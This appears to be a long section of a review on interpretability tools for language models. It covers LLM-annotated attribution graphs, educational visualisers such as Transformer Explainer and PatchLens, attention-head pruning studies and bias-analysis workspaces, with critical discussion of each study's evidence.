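How the experts worked is at least as informative as the scores. Expert 1 compared two features side by side and saw that one was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while the other was active only on "state". Both labels were accurate, so someone checking one feature at a time would have accepted both. Expert 2 liked to read the clusters of explanations before the passages. For one feature, the clusters suggested the word "missing", and the expert rejected the label after finding few matches. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". This happened with three features. The other two experts read the passages first and did not have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence before the explanation.

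Two experts gave the automatic scores little or no weight, and the third consulted them but never changed a decision because of them.

### Letting a language model annotate the graph

Grouping and naming the features in one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give this work to GPT-5 mini. The model first describes each feature from five text passages and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups called supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a small graph costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

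Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activate a feature in the supernode.

| Supernodes | Correct feature found | Correct passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
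| Made by GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Made by GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Made at random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini groups features with similar descriptions and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group belong together. A person may group features with quite different descriptions because they do the same job on this prompt, and would lose points for it. People and GPT-5 mini did equally well in the second test.

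A more direct check used 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can first work out the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs and missed it in two. The remaining graph had none to find. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so they matter to the model's computation.

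However, the researchers knew in advance what to look for. On arithmetic, where earlier work has also described the mechanism, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture it. The method ignores which layer and token a feature belongs to and how features influence each other, although a human reader uses all of this information. Patel and colleagues also mention two alternative methods, clustering neurons by their attribution patterns and grouping features by how they respond to a set of related test prompts.

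### What is left for a person to look at?

When annotating graphs takes little effort, researchers can search for interesting ones without a question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and read the ten most promising themselves. They found two worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. Alternatively, "North" after "follow" may simply suggest rivers. Intervening on the river features would help to decide between these explanations.

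In this search, people read 1% of the graphs and rejected most of those. They still had to judge whether a result was surprising, think of a more ordinary explanation and choose a test. GPT-5.4 made the first selection using the researchers' criteria, so the search would probably miss anything the researchers hadn't thought of. Reading a few graphs at random would help estimate how much it misses. One of DECODE's experts suggested a similar check for the classifier's most confident labels.

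Another approach replaces the graph with written descriptions. Anthropic has trained Claude to describe its own hidden states in words, using what it calls natural language autoencoders, and offers a viewer for several open models on Neuronpedia. These descriptions helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. A sentence is easier to read than a graph with 55 nodes, but it can be just as wrong as a feature label. In the Opus case, the researchers could check the descriptions against the training data.

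Researchers who check descriptions or labels of a model's features need the original passages, similar features for comparison, and a way to try their own examples. Neuronpedia and Circuit Tracer provide much of this, but DECODE shows only a fixed set of passages. One of its experts wanted to type in a new sentence and see whether the feature responded.

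## What do people who are new to language models need to see?

When a chatbot cites a court case that does not exist, someone who has never studied language models might wonder how such a program produces text at all, or why it wrote that particular sentence. Most teaching tools explain the transformer's parts, which answers the first question but not the second. PatchLens lets newcomers investigate a single answer, using prompts they write themselves.

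### Watching a transformer run

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that downloads the small version of GPT-2 and runs it in the user's browser. The user types a sentence, and coloured bands trace its tokens from left to right through the attention step and the feed-forward network to a list of likely next words. The width of a band reflects the length of the vectors at that point. This version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, but the page draws only one layer and one head at a time. Users can click on the attention step to see the calculation, from the products of queries and keys to the final weights.

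In a preliminary study with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post, but some did not know where to look first. The designers then added a card with 20 short pages of text that guides beginners through the picture and highlights what to click.

Users can also change how the software picks the next word. The temperature $T$ divides every word's score $z_i$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

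For three invented words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Anyone who moves the temperature slider can see that temperature, often called a "creativity" setting, only makes the probabilities of the possible next words more or less even and doesn't change their ranking.

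### Does it teach more than a blog post or a video?

More than 490,000 people have used the site, which suggests interest but doesn't measure learning. To test whether people learn from the tool, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who said they knew little about generative AI. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, a blog post about GPT-2 or a popular video from the channel 3Blue1Brown, and allowed up to 45 minutes. Participants then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on topics such as what queries, keys and values do. The final sample had 30 people in each group. Those who had used the tool got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 in both comparisons).

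This is fairly good evidence that the tool teaches the parts of a transformer better than those two alternatives, at least for an hour or so, but it is weaker than the p-values suggest. The tests were one-sided, so they could only detect an advantage for the tool, and two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.04. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, for reasons such as rushing the quiz or failing easy questions about the material. They did this after assigning people to groups, and the easy questions differed between groups, so the remaining participants may not have been equally motivated between groups.

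The results by topic fit the designers' explanation that interaction helps. Tool users did particularly well on output probabilities, which they could manipulate directly, and comparatively badly on the feed-forward network, the only topic without its own interactive element.

People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool users did, but scored lower on the quiz. One commented that the material "was not confusing, but hard to retain". Asking newcomers whether an explanation was clear is therefore a poor way to test it, although many designers have little else to go on. *AnimatedLLM*, for example, reports only that feedback was generally positive when high-school students tried early versions at a university open day and other outreach events.

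### What the workshop changed

The thirteen philosophy graduate students who helped to shape PatchLens had trouble with heatmaps, but not with finding things to investigate. Lincroft and colleagues report that nine of the ten who finished the logit-lens notebook saw signs of interesting behaviour in their own prompts. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not tell whether this reflected the model's general behaviour, and one prompt would not have been enough to establish that.

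Most students had only seen a chatbot's finished reply, and they were confused that the model predicts a next word at every position in the prompt. Discussing this took up much of the session. Several also doubted that the exercise applied to their own questions, because the workshop used a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. Some students, mainly those who had been most confident before, left less confident that they could explain how these models work. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from ordinary confusion.

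They combined these observations with earlier research on learning from simulations and arrived at five design goals:

| Difficulty | Design goal | What PatchLens does |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states are unreadable, and newcomers cannot connect a heatmap to the model | Show each state as words, at its place in the model | Puts a word in every cell of the grid and draws arrows between layers |
| People can run a technique without knowing what to ask | Offer guided experiments before independent use | Provides worked examples, with hints that become more specific on request |
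| A failed experiment looks like a broken tool | Make sure that early experiments give a clear result | Uses guided prompts that the authors have tested |
| A result does not reveal its own limits | Explain each result and its limits in the same place | Adds plain-language notes to each view |
| The model is not the chatbot people know | Use large models and correct false expectations | Runs models with up to 405 billion parameters and opens with slides about the difference |

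### Patching by dragging

PatchLens draws a logit-lens grid with one row per token and one column per layer. Clicking a cell lists the ten highest-ranked words for that hidden state and highlights the earlier tokens and layers that could have influenced it.

To patch, the user loads two prompts that differ only in the landmark, such as the Colosseum prompt and a version about the Eiffel Tower. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The user drags the cell for this state onto the last piece of "Colosseum" in the same layer of the other grid. A third grid shows the patched run, with different colours for the inserted state, the cells it changed and the cells it could not reach. The model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome".

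The user has read the words in a cell, moved the cell and seen the answer change, without writing any code. This result doesn't show that the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower in layer 20, though a user could easily conclude that it does. A patch at layer 15 or 25 might have worked too, and a different pair of landmarks might have behaved differently. A researcher would try many layers, positions and prompts. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time to keep the idea simple, and Lincroft and colleagues turned down a request for more.

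That request came from a pilot with ten other philosophy students. Nine of them completed a standard usability questionnaire, rating the tool 51.9 out of 100 on average, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The students could not navigate the tool without a teacher, so the designers built the teacher's guidance into it. Two students also lost confidence in the tool because a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results, and the designers fixed that bug.

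### How to read an inconclusive result

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI but were interested in how it works. They randomly assigned 32 to a guided PatchLens tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
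|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 (mean) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 (mean) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |

Transformer Explainer's group scored 1.22 questions higher than PatchLens's group. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to one of 0.34 for PatchLens. The data are reasonably compatible with any difference in this range, including none. The study therefore doesn't show that Transformer Explainer teaches more or that the tools are equally good, but it makes a large advantage for PatchLens on this test very unlikely.

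With 61 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reliably detecting a difference of 1.22 would have taken roughly 200 people (61 × (2.20 / 1.22)²).

The test may also have put PatchLens at a slight disadvantage. Three of the four answers to one question, including the correct one, contained the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never used. Without that question, the gap is 0.91 out of 12. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups left the gap at 1.28. The estimate favoured Transformer Explainer in every version of the analysis that Lincroft and colleagues tried.

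Nobody took the test before using a tool, and every group used one, so the scores do not show how much either tool taught. Random guessing would give 3.25 correct answers on average, but most participants used chatbots several times a week and would probably have scored higher than that without either tool.

The PatchLens group also rated its understanding slightly higher, although it scored lower. Its self-ratings exceeded its accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one for the other group. This comparison is crude because it converts a five-point rating into a percentage, but Lincroft and colleagues see a resemblance between the PatchLens group and the data scientists who trusted interpretability displays too much.

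### Who asks their own questions?

The two groups differed much more clearly in the prompts they ran than in their scores. The PatchLens group ran 211 distinct prompts that were not among the tool's examples, and the Transformer Explainer group ran 27. Of those 27 prompts, 26 only added words to the sentence that Transformer Explainer displays when it opens.

Part of the reason is that PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one's own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already on the screen, and nine people never changed it. The counts therefore reflect the design of each tool as well as people's curiosity. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, because many participants in Cho and colleagues' study said that entering their own text was especially helpful.

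The content of the prompts is more revealing. One unit of the tutorial shows that the model cannot draw on earlier conversations. In its prompt, the user claims to have named a favourite colour before, and the text stops where the colour should come. One participant changed the colour to a kind of pet and asked, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Fourteen participants made up their own arithmetic patterns after seeing an example. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that newcomers need a type of question they can vary, not just permission to type anything. This seems right and would be easy to apply to other tools.

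The group wrote more prompts but did not score higher. The paper reports the number of prompts but not the number of successful patches, so it is unclear how many people managed to patch, the step that distinguishes PatchLens. One participant spent a lot of time dragging and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work".

The comments suggest that one group had trouble with Transformer Explainer's terms and the other with PatchLens's controls. The percentages are rough because the two people who coded the comments often disagreed at first and settled their differences by discussion. Lincroft and colleagues propose teaching the architecture before patching, which would also give learners the vocabulary, but they have not tested this yet.

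### Letting a language model explain the picture

ELIA, by Eidt and Feldhus, leaves the displays complicated and adds an explanation in words. It analyses OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they produce the following:

- **An attribution heatmap** estimates how much each input token influenced each output token. "France" has the highest score.
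- **Function vectors** compare the prompt with known types of task. Each vector is the average final hidden state of five example prompts, and this prompt is close to the one for country capitals.
- **A circuit graph**, a small version of the attribution graphs that researchers use, links features with labels such as "article usage" and "country-related terms".

Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives each picture with a summary of the data and writes a few paragraphs about it. The same model then splits its own text into separate claims. Software checks the numerical claims against the data, and Qwen judges whether the vaguer ones are plausible. Added up by type of analysis, the results were:

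| Analysis | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
| Attribution heatmaps | 181 of 204 (89%) |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 (97%) |
| Circuit graphs | 297 of 308 (96%) |

Roughly one in nine claims about heatmaps was wrong or unsupported, and newcomers are the readers least able to notice. Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit results as "uniformly perfect", which is inconsistent with their own figures.

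A claim can also pass the check without being very informative. In one explanation of a circuit graph, Qwen wrote that high activation levels "suggest a strong confidence in the model's output". This passed the check because late layers generally combine information to produce the output. But the strength of a feature doesn't measure confidence, and the probability of the next word would have been a much better measure. Other accepted claims, such as one calling the late layers a "decision-making hub", would apply to almost any prompt.

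These checks only test whether the text matches the picture. To test whether the circuit graphs reflect the model, Eidt and Feldhus also removed the selected features from the computation. This changed the output much more than removing random features did, so the graphs do pick out features that matter to the output.

### Did ELIA close the gap between novices and experts?

Eidt and Feldhus say that the written explanations helped to bridge the knowledge gap. But average scores in their study of 18 computer science undergraduates ranged only from 95% to 100%, so a gap would have been hard to detect. The test had nine questions, three for each analysis, and novices missed less than half a question on average.

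Everyone also saw the explanations, so we can't tell whether they helped. Participants often relied on the person running the session for context, which may have raised the scores as well. A better study would give half the participants the same pictures without the explanations and ask harder questions, such as which of two conclusions a graph supports. It would also include some of the domain experts and policymakers whom Eidt and Feldhus hope to reach, since none took part in this one.

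The students' opinions of the displays are more useful. They rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use and often felt overwhelmed by the full circuit graph. They preferred a three-dimensional scatterplot and a view that isolates the connections of one feature. Their complaint about heatmaps is more credible because it matches what the philosophy students said. Their praise for the scatterplot is a less reliable guide, because a projection can look clear and still misplace the points.

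### Are language models harder to learn about than other topics?

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) compared interactive articles with PDF versions and with no tutorial in a study of 605 people. The study assigned each participant one of four topics: fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, or language models.

Google PAIR's article *What Have Language Models Learned?*, also called *Fill in the Blank*, lets readers hide or change a word in a sentence and watch BERT's predictions shift. For a sentence about what people buy in New York, BERT's likely words include "clothes", "books" and "art", while for another state they include "cattle". BERT also predicts that people called Elsie are older than people called Lauren. The article shows none of the model's internals, but newcomers can make controlled comparisons by changing one word at a time.

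Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups, though not significantly for people without a tutorial. People who used the interactive article nevertheless rated their knowledge of AI higher than before (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56). Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics and that learners need more guidance. Lincroft and colleagues suspect the display caused the problem and that showing internal states might help.

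The interactive group's scores may have fallen because the questions were harder after the tutorial, not because people had become more confused. The questions before the tutorial were about a model that summarised scientific papers, and those afterwards were about a lawyer who used a chatbot. The fairness scores also suggest that the two sets of questions differed in difficulty. People who received no tutorial improved from 0.39 to 0.75, more than those who used the interactive article (0.47 to 0.77), and they are unlikely to have learned that much without a tutorial.

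Comparing the groups with one another is more reliable, and a regression across all topics found no significant difference between the groups given the interactive article, the PDF and no tutorial. The test was also a poor match for Fill in the Blank, which is mainly about learned associations and gender bias. For example, knowing that BERT associates "Jim" with masculine jobs does not help much with a question about invented court cases.

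### Training a model instead of inspecting one

Newcomers can also learn about errors by watching a model being trained. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) presents the Little Language Machine, which trains a transformer with a few million parameters in the browser. Learners choose a text, such as a collection of children's stories, and within minutes the output changes from random characters to more or less coherent sentences.

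A group of 162 first-year students in Finland explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text, once before and once after a homework task with the tool. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had translated badly from English to Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. There was no comparison group, so some of this change could come from thinking about the same question twice.

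The lesson also applies only partly to commercial chatbots. A tiny model writes nonsense because it was trained on too little text, as many students said afterwards. A large model can invent a court case despite being trained on plenty of text. According to the answer key for Lincroft and colleagues' test, it produces false statements the same way it produces true ones, by predicting likely text. A student could understand the small model's errors and then wrongly explain a chatbot's errors the same way.

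It is also uncertain whether understanding how a language model works makes people better at using chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and led them to ignore more of the correct ones. A two-hour workshop studied by Clerc and colleagues improved how students worded their questions and judged the replies. Neither the Transformer Explainer study nor the PatchLens study tested whether participants got better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

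## How does a tool for improving a model differ from one for explaining its use of language?

Practitioners mostly want to improve the model, while linguists mostly want an explanation of how it uses language. Brath and colleagues likewise separate finding bugs from learning about language as a system. Both kinds of user may work with the same display, such as an attention map, and most of the differences lie in what they feed into it and what they do afterwards.

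| | Improving a model | Explaining its use of language |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What should I change? | Which distinctions has the model learned, and does it use them? |
| Examples | Failures, and inputs typical of real use | Sentence pairs that differ in one respect |
| Comparison | Two versions of the model on the same inputs | Two kinds of sentence in the same model |
| Faithfulness | Enough to suggest a change worth testing | As high as possible, because the claim is about the model itself |
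| Success | A measured gain on new data, without serious losses elsewhere | A prediction that could have failed and did not |

An engineer starts from a model's failures because she has to fix them. Those failures are hard for a linguist to learn from, because misclassified documents differ in length, topic, vocabulary and grammar, so any pattern among them has many possible causes. The linguist's pairs about keys and cabinets avoid this problem, but they are less useful to the engineer. Customers rarely write such pairs, and a model that handles them badly may still get 99% of its real inputs right.

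For a given sentence, Attention Flows overlays a model's attention before and after fine-tuning, which suits an engineer who wants to know what her training changed. A linguist would more often keep the same model and vary the sentence.

The two aims differ most in how faithfully a tool must represent what the model does. Suppose a heatmap wrongly suggests that a classifier relies on job titles. An engineer adds 500 training documents that mention job titles, and accuracy on new documents rises from 88% to 90%. The gain is real despite the wrong diagnosis, perhaps because any 500 extra documents would have helped. A linguist who concludes from the same heatmap that the model treats job titles as a special class of words is mistaken. The engineer still needs some faithfulness, because she cannot test a change on every kind of input, and a wrong diagnosis makes the change's side effects harder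 to foresee.

### One attention head, two questions

Take the attention head that Clark and colleagues found for verbs and their direct objects. A linguist asks whether a head like this tracks the grammatical relation. An engineer asks whether the model gets worse at its task without it. The answers are independent, so there are four possible outcomes:

| Tracks the relation? | Does removal lower accuracy? | What the linguist concludes | What the engineer concludes |
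|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned the relation and may use it for this task | Keep the head |
| Yes | No | The model has learned the relation, but this task does not need it or another head can supply it | The head can go |
| No | Yes | The head does something else that matters | Keep the head, whatever it does |
| No | No | Nothing about direct objects | The head can go |

The engineer's decision depends only on the second column. The linguist starts with the first column, then uses the second to judge how much more she can claim.

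The top row is easy to overinterpret because a head that links verbs to objects may also do other things, and losing those could explain the drop in accuracy. To check, the linguist can separate the test questions that depend on who did what to whom from those that do not. The grammatical explanation looks good if removing the head lowers accuracy from 90% to 82% on the first set and from 90% to 89% on the second, but not if accuracy falls by five points on both.

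In the second row, the engineer can go wrong by testing heads one at a time. Suppose two heads both link verbs to objects, and the model keeps its accuracy of 90% after losing either one but falls to 75% after losing both. Each head would seem useless when tested alone, so the engineer might remove both and lower the model's accuracy.

### Pruning heads in 2019

Two studies from 2019 tried pruning, or removing, heads on a large scale. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked both the linguist's and the engineer's question. They trained transformers to translate from English and studied the encoder, which reads the English sentence. It had six layers with eight heads each.

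"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" classed an attention head as positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. It classed a head as syntactic if its accuracy on a grammatical relation was at least 10% higher than that of a rule based only on position. In one English-Russian translation model, the best head found a verb's direct object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the rule, which was too small a difference to count as syntactic. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

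To find out how many heads the model needed, they multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

The number $\lambda$ works like a price per head. If it is 0.01, training tends to close the gate of any head that lowers the translation loss by less than 0.01. In practice almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. The team measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one:

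| English-Russian training data | Encoder heads kept | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| WMT, a standard translation dataset | 10 of 48 | 0.15 |
| OpenSubtitles, film and television subtitles | 4 of 48 | 0.25 |

Attention heads with a recognisable function were pruned last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

An engineer would also want to know whether she could train a small model from scratch instead of pruning a large one. The researchers tested this by pruning all three types of attention in the WMT model. The full model, with 144 heads, scored 29.6. The pruned model, with 26 heads, scored 28.90, while a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

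For a linguist, the result is encouraging but less direct evidence. The encoder kept learning while the gates closed, and some functions moved between heads. Positional heads, for instance, began to follow grammatical relations as well. The pruned encoder therefore differs from the one whose heads the team had labelled. The experiment shows that heads like these are useful to a translation model, but not that the original model relied on any particular one.

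Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without training them further. They used a larger English-French translation model and a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01), compared with about one expected by chance. Four of those eight improved the translations, and the largest drop from removing any one head was 0.53 BLEU, from a score of 36.05.

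They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. This did not significantly reduce BERT's performance for any layer. In the translation model, most layers worked with one head, but reducing the last layer of the attention that connects the translation to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points.

To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues ranked them by a quick estimate of importance:

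$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is a switch that is 1 when head $h$ is on and 0 when it is off, and $L(x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$. The formula measures how much the loss changes when the switch's value changes slightly. The absolute value keeps opposite effects from cancelling out. If turning a head down raises the loss by 0.2 on one sentence and lowers it by 0.2 on another, the average without the absolute value is 0, even though the head affects both.

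When heads were removed in this order, the translation model could lose 20% of them and BERT 40% without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. The practical gain was modest even with half of BERT's heads removed, which is more than it could lose without noticeable harm. BERT then processed up to 17.5% more examples per second in large batches, but only 1.9% more when processing them one at a time.

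Extra training is probably the main reason the two studies seem to disagree about how many heads a model needs. When Michel and colleagues left the encoder with 20% of its heads, BLEU fell to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept about the same share (10 of 48) and lost 0.15 BLEU, because further training let the remaining heads adapt. The models and data differ too, so the comparison is rough.

The gates and importance scores that the two methods used to choose which heads to remove depend only on the loss, not on a head's linguistic function. Engineers could already prune heads without visualisations in 2019, though AttentionViz's interviewees hoped that seeing two heads behave alike would help with pruning.

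### What later studies remove and what they measure

Later researchers have mostly kept the method and improved the controls. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) identified heads associated with functions such as retrieving information, and compared removing them with removing the same number of random heads. Removing the chosen heads sometimes reduced accuracy to zero, while removing random ones did little damage. *Focusing on Language* (2025) switched off the 2% of heads most specific to one language in a multilingual model, which worsened predictions in that language more than switching off random heads did. The study also measured the effect on all the other languages, because a head whose removal harms every language equally isn't specific to any of them.

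*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially harms one task and hardly affects unrelated ones. Voita and colleagues defined a syntactic head by where it attends, whereas this definition depends only on the damage caused by removing the head. It is a good definition for an engineer. A linguist could also use it to learn that a head matters for translation, for example, but not which words the head connects or why.

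*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) comes closer to a linguist's question by studying how attention heads help to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Removing the specialised heads hurt performance more than removing others. In the smaller model, one head mattered most early in training and its neighbour mattered most later, so a linguist who examined only the finished model would have missed the first head's role. The study also found signs that the heads' functions overlap, as Michel and colleagues had.

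How researchers remove a head also matters. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) replaces all of a head's scores with a huge negative number before the softmax, to bring its attention weights close to zero. As described, this can't work, because the weights in each row must sum to 1. Equal scores produce equal weights, so the head would average over all the tokens. The code may differ from the description. An averaging head still adds something to the hidden state, so an engineer who plans to delete heads should test deletion itself.

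Theory now offers some reasons why heads can be both specialised and dispensable. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the number of removable heads is roughly the number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. With 12 heads and 4 features, about 8 heads could be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading capacity over several heads reduces interference between the relations a model has to represent, but that heads which are too small can't represent a relation at all. The number of features in real language is unknown, so an engineer can't use either result to work out how many heads to remove from her own model.

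### One workspace for both aims

The adapter workspace by Sevastjanova and colleagues tries to serve both kinds of user. When they built it, the AdapterHub repository held almost 400 adapters for 72 tasks and 50 languages, and choosing among them is a practitioner's problem. The material for the comparison, paired word lists such as male and female names, is closer to a linguist's. The two researchers they interviewed described five tasks:

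1. Compare several models, or several layers of one model.
2. Check whether the model's vectors separate the two lists in a pair.
3. See how different concepts relate, for example whether the model represents names and pronouns in similar ways.
4. Find unexpected associations, such as a positive word that triggers a negative prediction.
5. Connect the vectors with the model's behaviour.

The fifth task connects the two aims. If a model separates two groups of words in its vectors but treats them alike in its predictions, the linguist has found a distinction that the model doesn't use, which gives the engineer nothing to repair.

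Two of the workspace's three views show vectors. One is a projection, and the other places each word by its average cosine similarity to two anchor lists. If the lists are male and female pronouns, a name closer to the male pronouns appears on one side of a diagonal line. The third view shows how a classifier behaves. For each word, it takes every sentence containing that word in a collection of Yelp reviews and plots the share that the classifier labels negative. This view showed that one sentiment classifier, trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, gave negative labels more often than another, even to sentences that mention positive human qualities.

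An engineer can use this result directly to decide which classifier to check for excessive pessimism. It is a weaker answer to the fifth task, because the view puts predictions next to vectors but nobody changes a vector to see whether the prediction changes too. A review can also contain "cheerful" and be negative for another reason, such as cold food.

### A bias that disappeared in context

The workspace's main example is an adapter that Lauscher and colleagues had trained to reduce gender bias in BERT. Most of their tests showed that it worked. The exception was the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares, for instance, how close male and female pronouns are to words about science and words about art. According to this test, BERT had no significant bias to begin with, and the adapter reversed the bias rather than removing it.

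The test uses context-0 vectors, which come from words on their own. The two researchers from the interviews compared these with vectors from real sentences, averaging up to 300 occurrences of each word. In layer 11 they found the following:

| Vectors for people's names | BERT before debiasing | BERT with the debiasing adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone (context-0) | Slightly closer to male pronouns | Mostly closer to female pronouns, even male names |
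| Word in sentences | Male names closer to male pronouns, female names to female ones | No visible separation by gender |

In the context-0 vectors, even the names of countries had moved towards the female pronouns, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. The new bias was absent when the words appeared in sentences. Sevastjanova and colleagues conclude that the reversal is an artefact of using words without context and that the adapter does remove gender information from the vectors the model normally uses.

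An engineer who relied on the association test might have rejected a useful adapter. Her users write sentences, so the lower row of the table matters more to her. However, the experts did not report a matching test of the model's behaviour for this case, so the example does not reach the fifth task. Even without visible separation, a classifier might still recover a name's gender from the full vector, and the researchers asked for probing classifiers to be added to the workspace.

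The linguistic finding, inferred by Sevastjanova and colleagues, is that most of the models get a name's gender from the surrounding sentence and not from the name. This fits the table, but the reviews were not a controlled set, and sentences about Anna probably contain "she" more often than sentences about Peter do. A linguist could separate the two sources by putting both names into otherwise identical sentences, such as "Anna ordered the soup" and "Peter ordered the soup". If the names' vectors still differed by gender, the difference would have to come from the names. One sentiment classifier, SST-2, did separate names by gender even without context. Its training data included phrases of one or two words, so a single word was less unusual as input.

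The experts also examined an adapter that recognises names of people and places. "Eswatini" had a similarity of only 0.31 to the lists of countries, while other countries scored about 0.8. One likely reason is that the country only adopted this name in 2018, long after the adapter's training texts appeared. "Jordan" and "Chad" were closer to people's names than to countries. These results are useful to an engineer, who could test the recogniser on sentences about all three countries and add training examples if it fails. The results for "Jordan" and "Chad" would hardly surprise a linguist, since both are also men's names.

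The experts liked being able to check an adapter for side effects, because people usually test an adapter only on the task it was trained for. But Sevastjanova and colleagues acknowledge that the workspace only supports exploration and doesn't suggest how to improve an adapter. They also did not use it to produce a better one.

### How often does explanation lead to improvement?

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether and how interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of language processing. It draws on a citation network of 185,384 papers built around two leading conferences, and a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom did not work in the subfield.

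Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. More than 33% of the outside papers strongly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed a new method. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, though many cited some. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such highly cited work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

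In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents called interpretability research important. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People working in the subfield rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may mainly read its best papers. For work on bias, 72% considered interpretability very important, but 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large language models.

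These figures don't measure how often explanations lead to better models. The 33% comes from papers that a citation service had already marked as strongly influenced, and a new method is not necessarily an improvement. The study also defines its subject broadly. It includes datasets that test a model for stereotypes, which helped researchers develop new ways to reduce bias but don't examine the model's internal workings. A better estimate would require following a random sample of published explanations for several years and counting the tested gains. The survey is more informative about researchers than about industry, since only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research.

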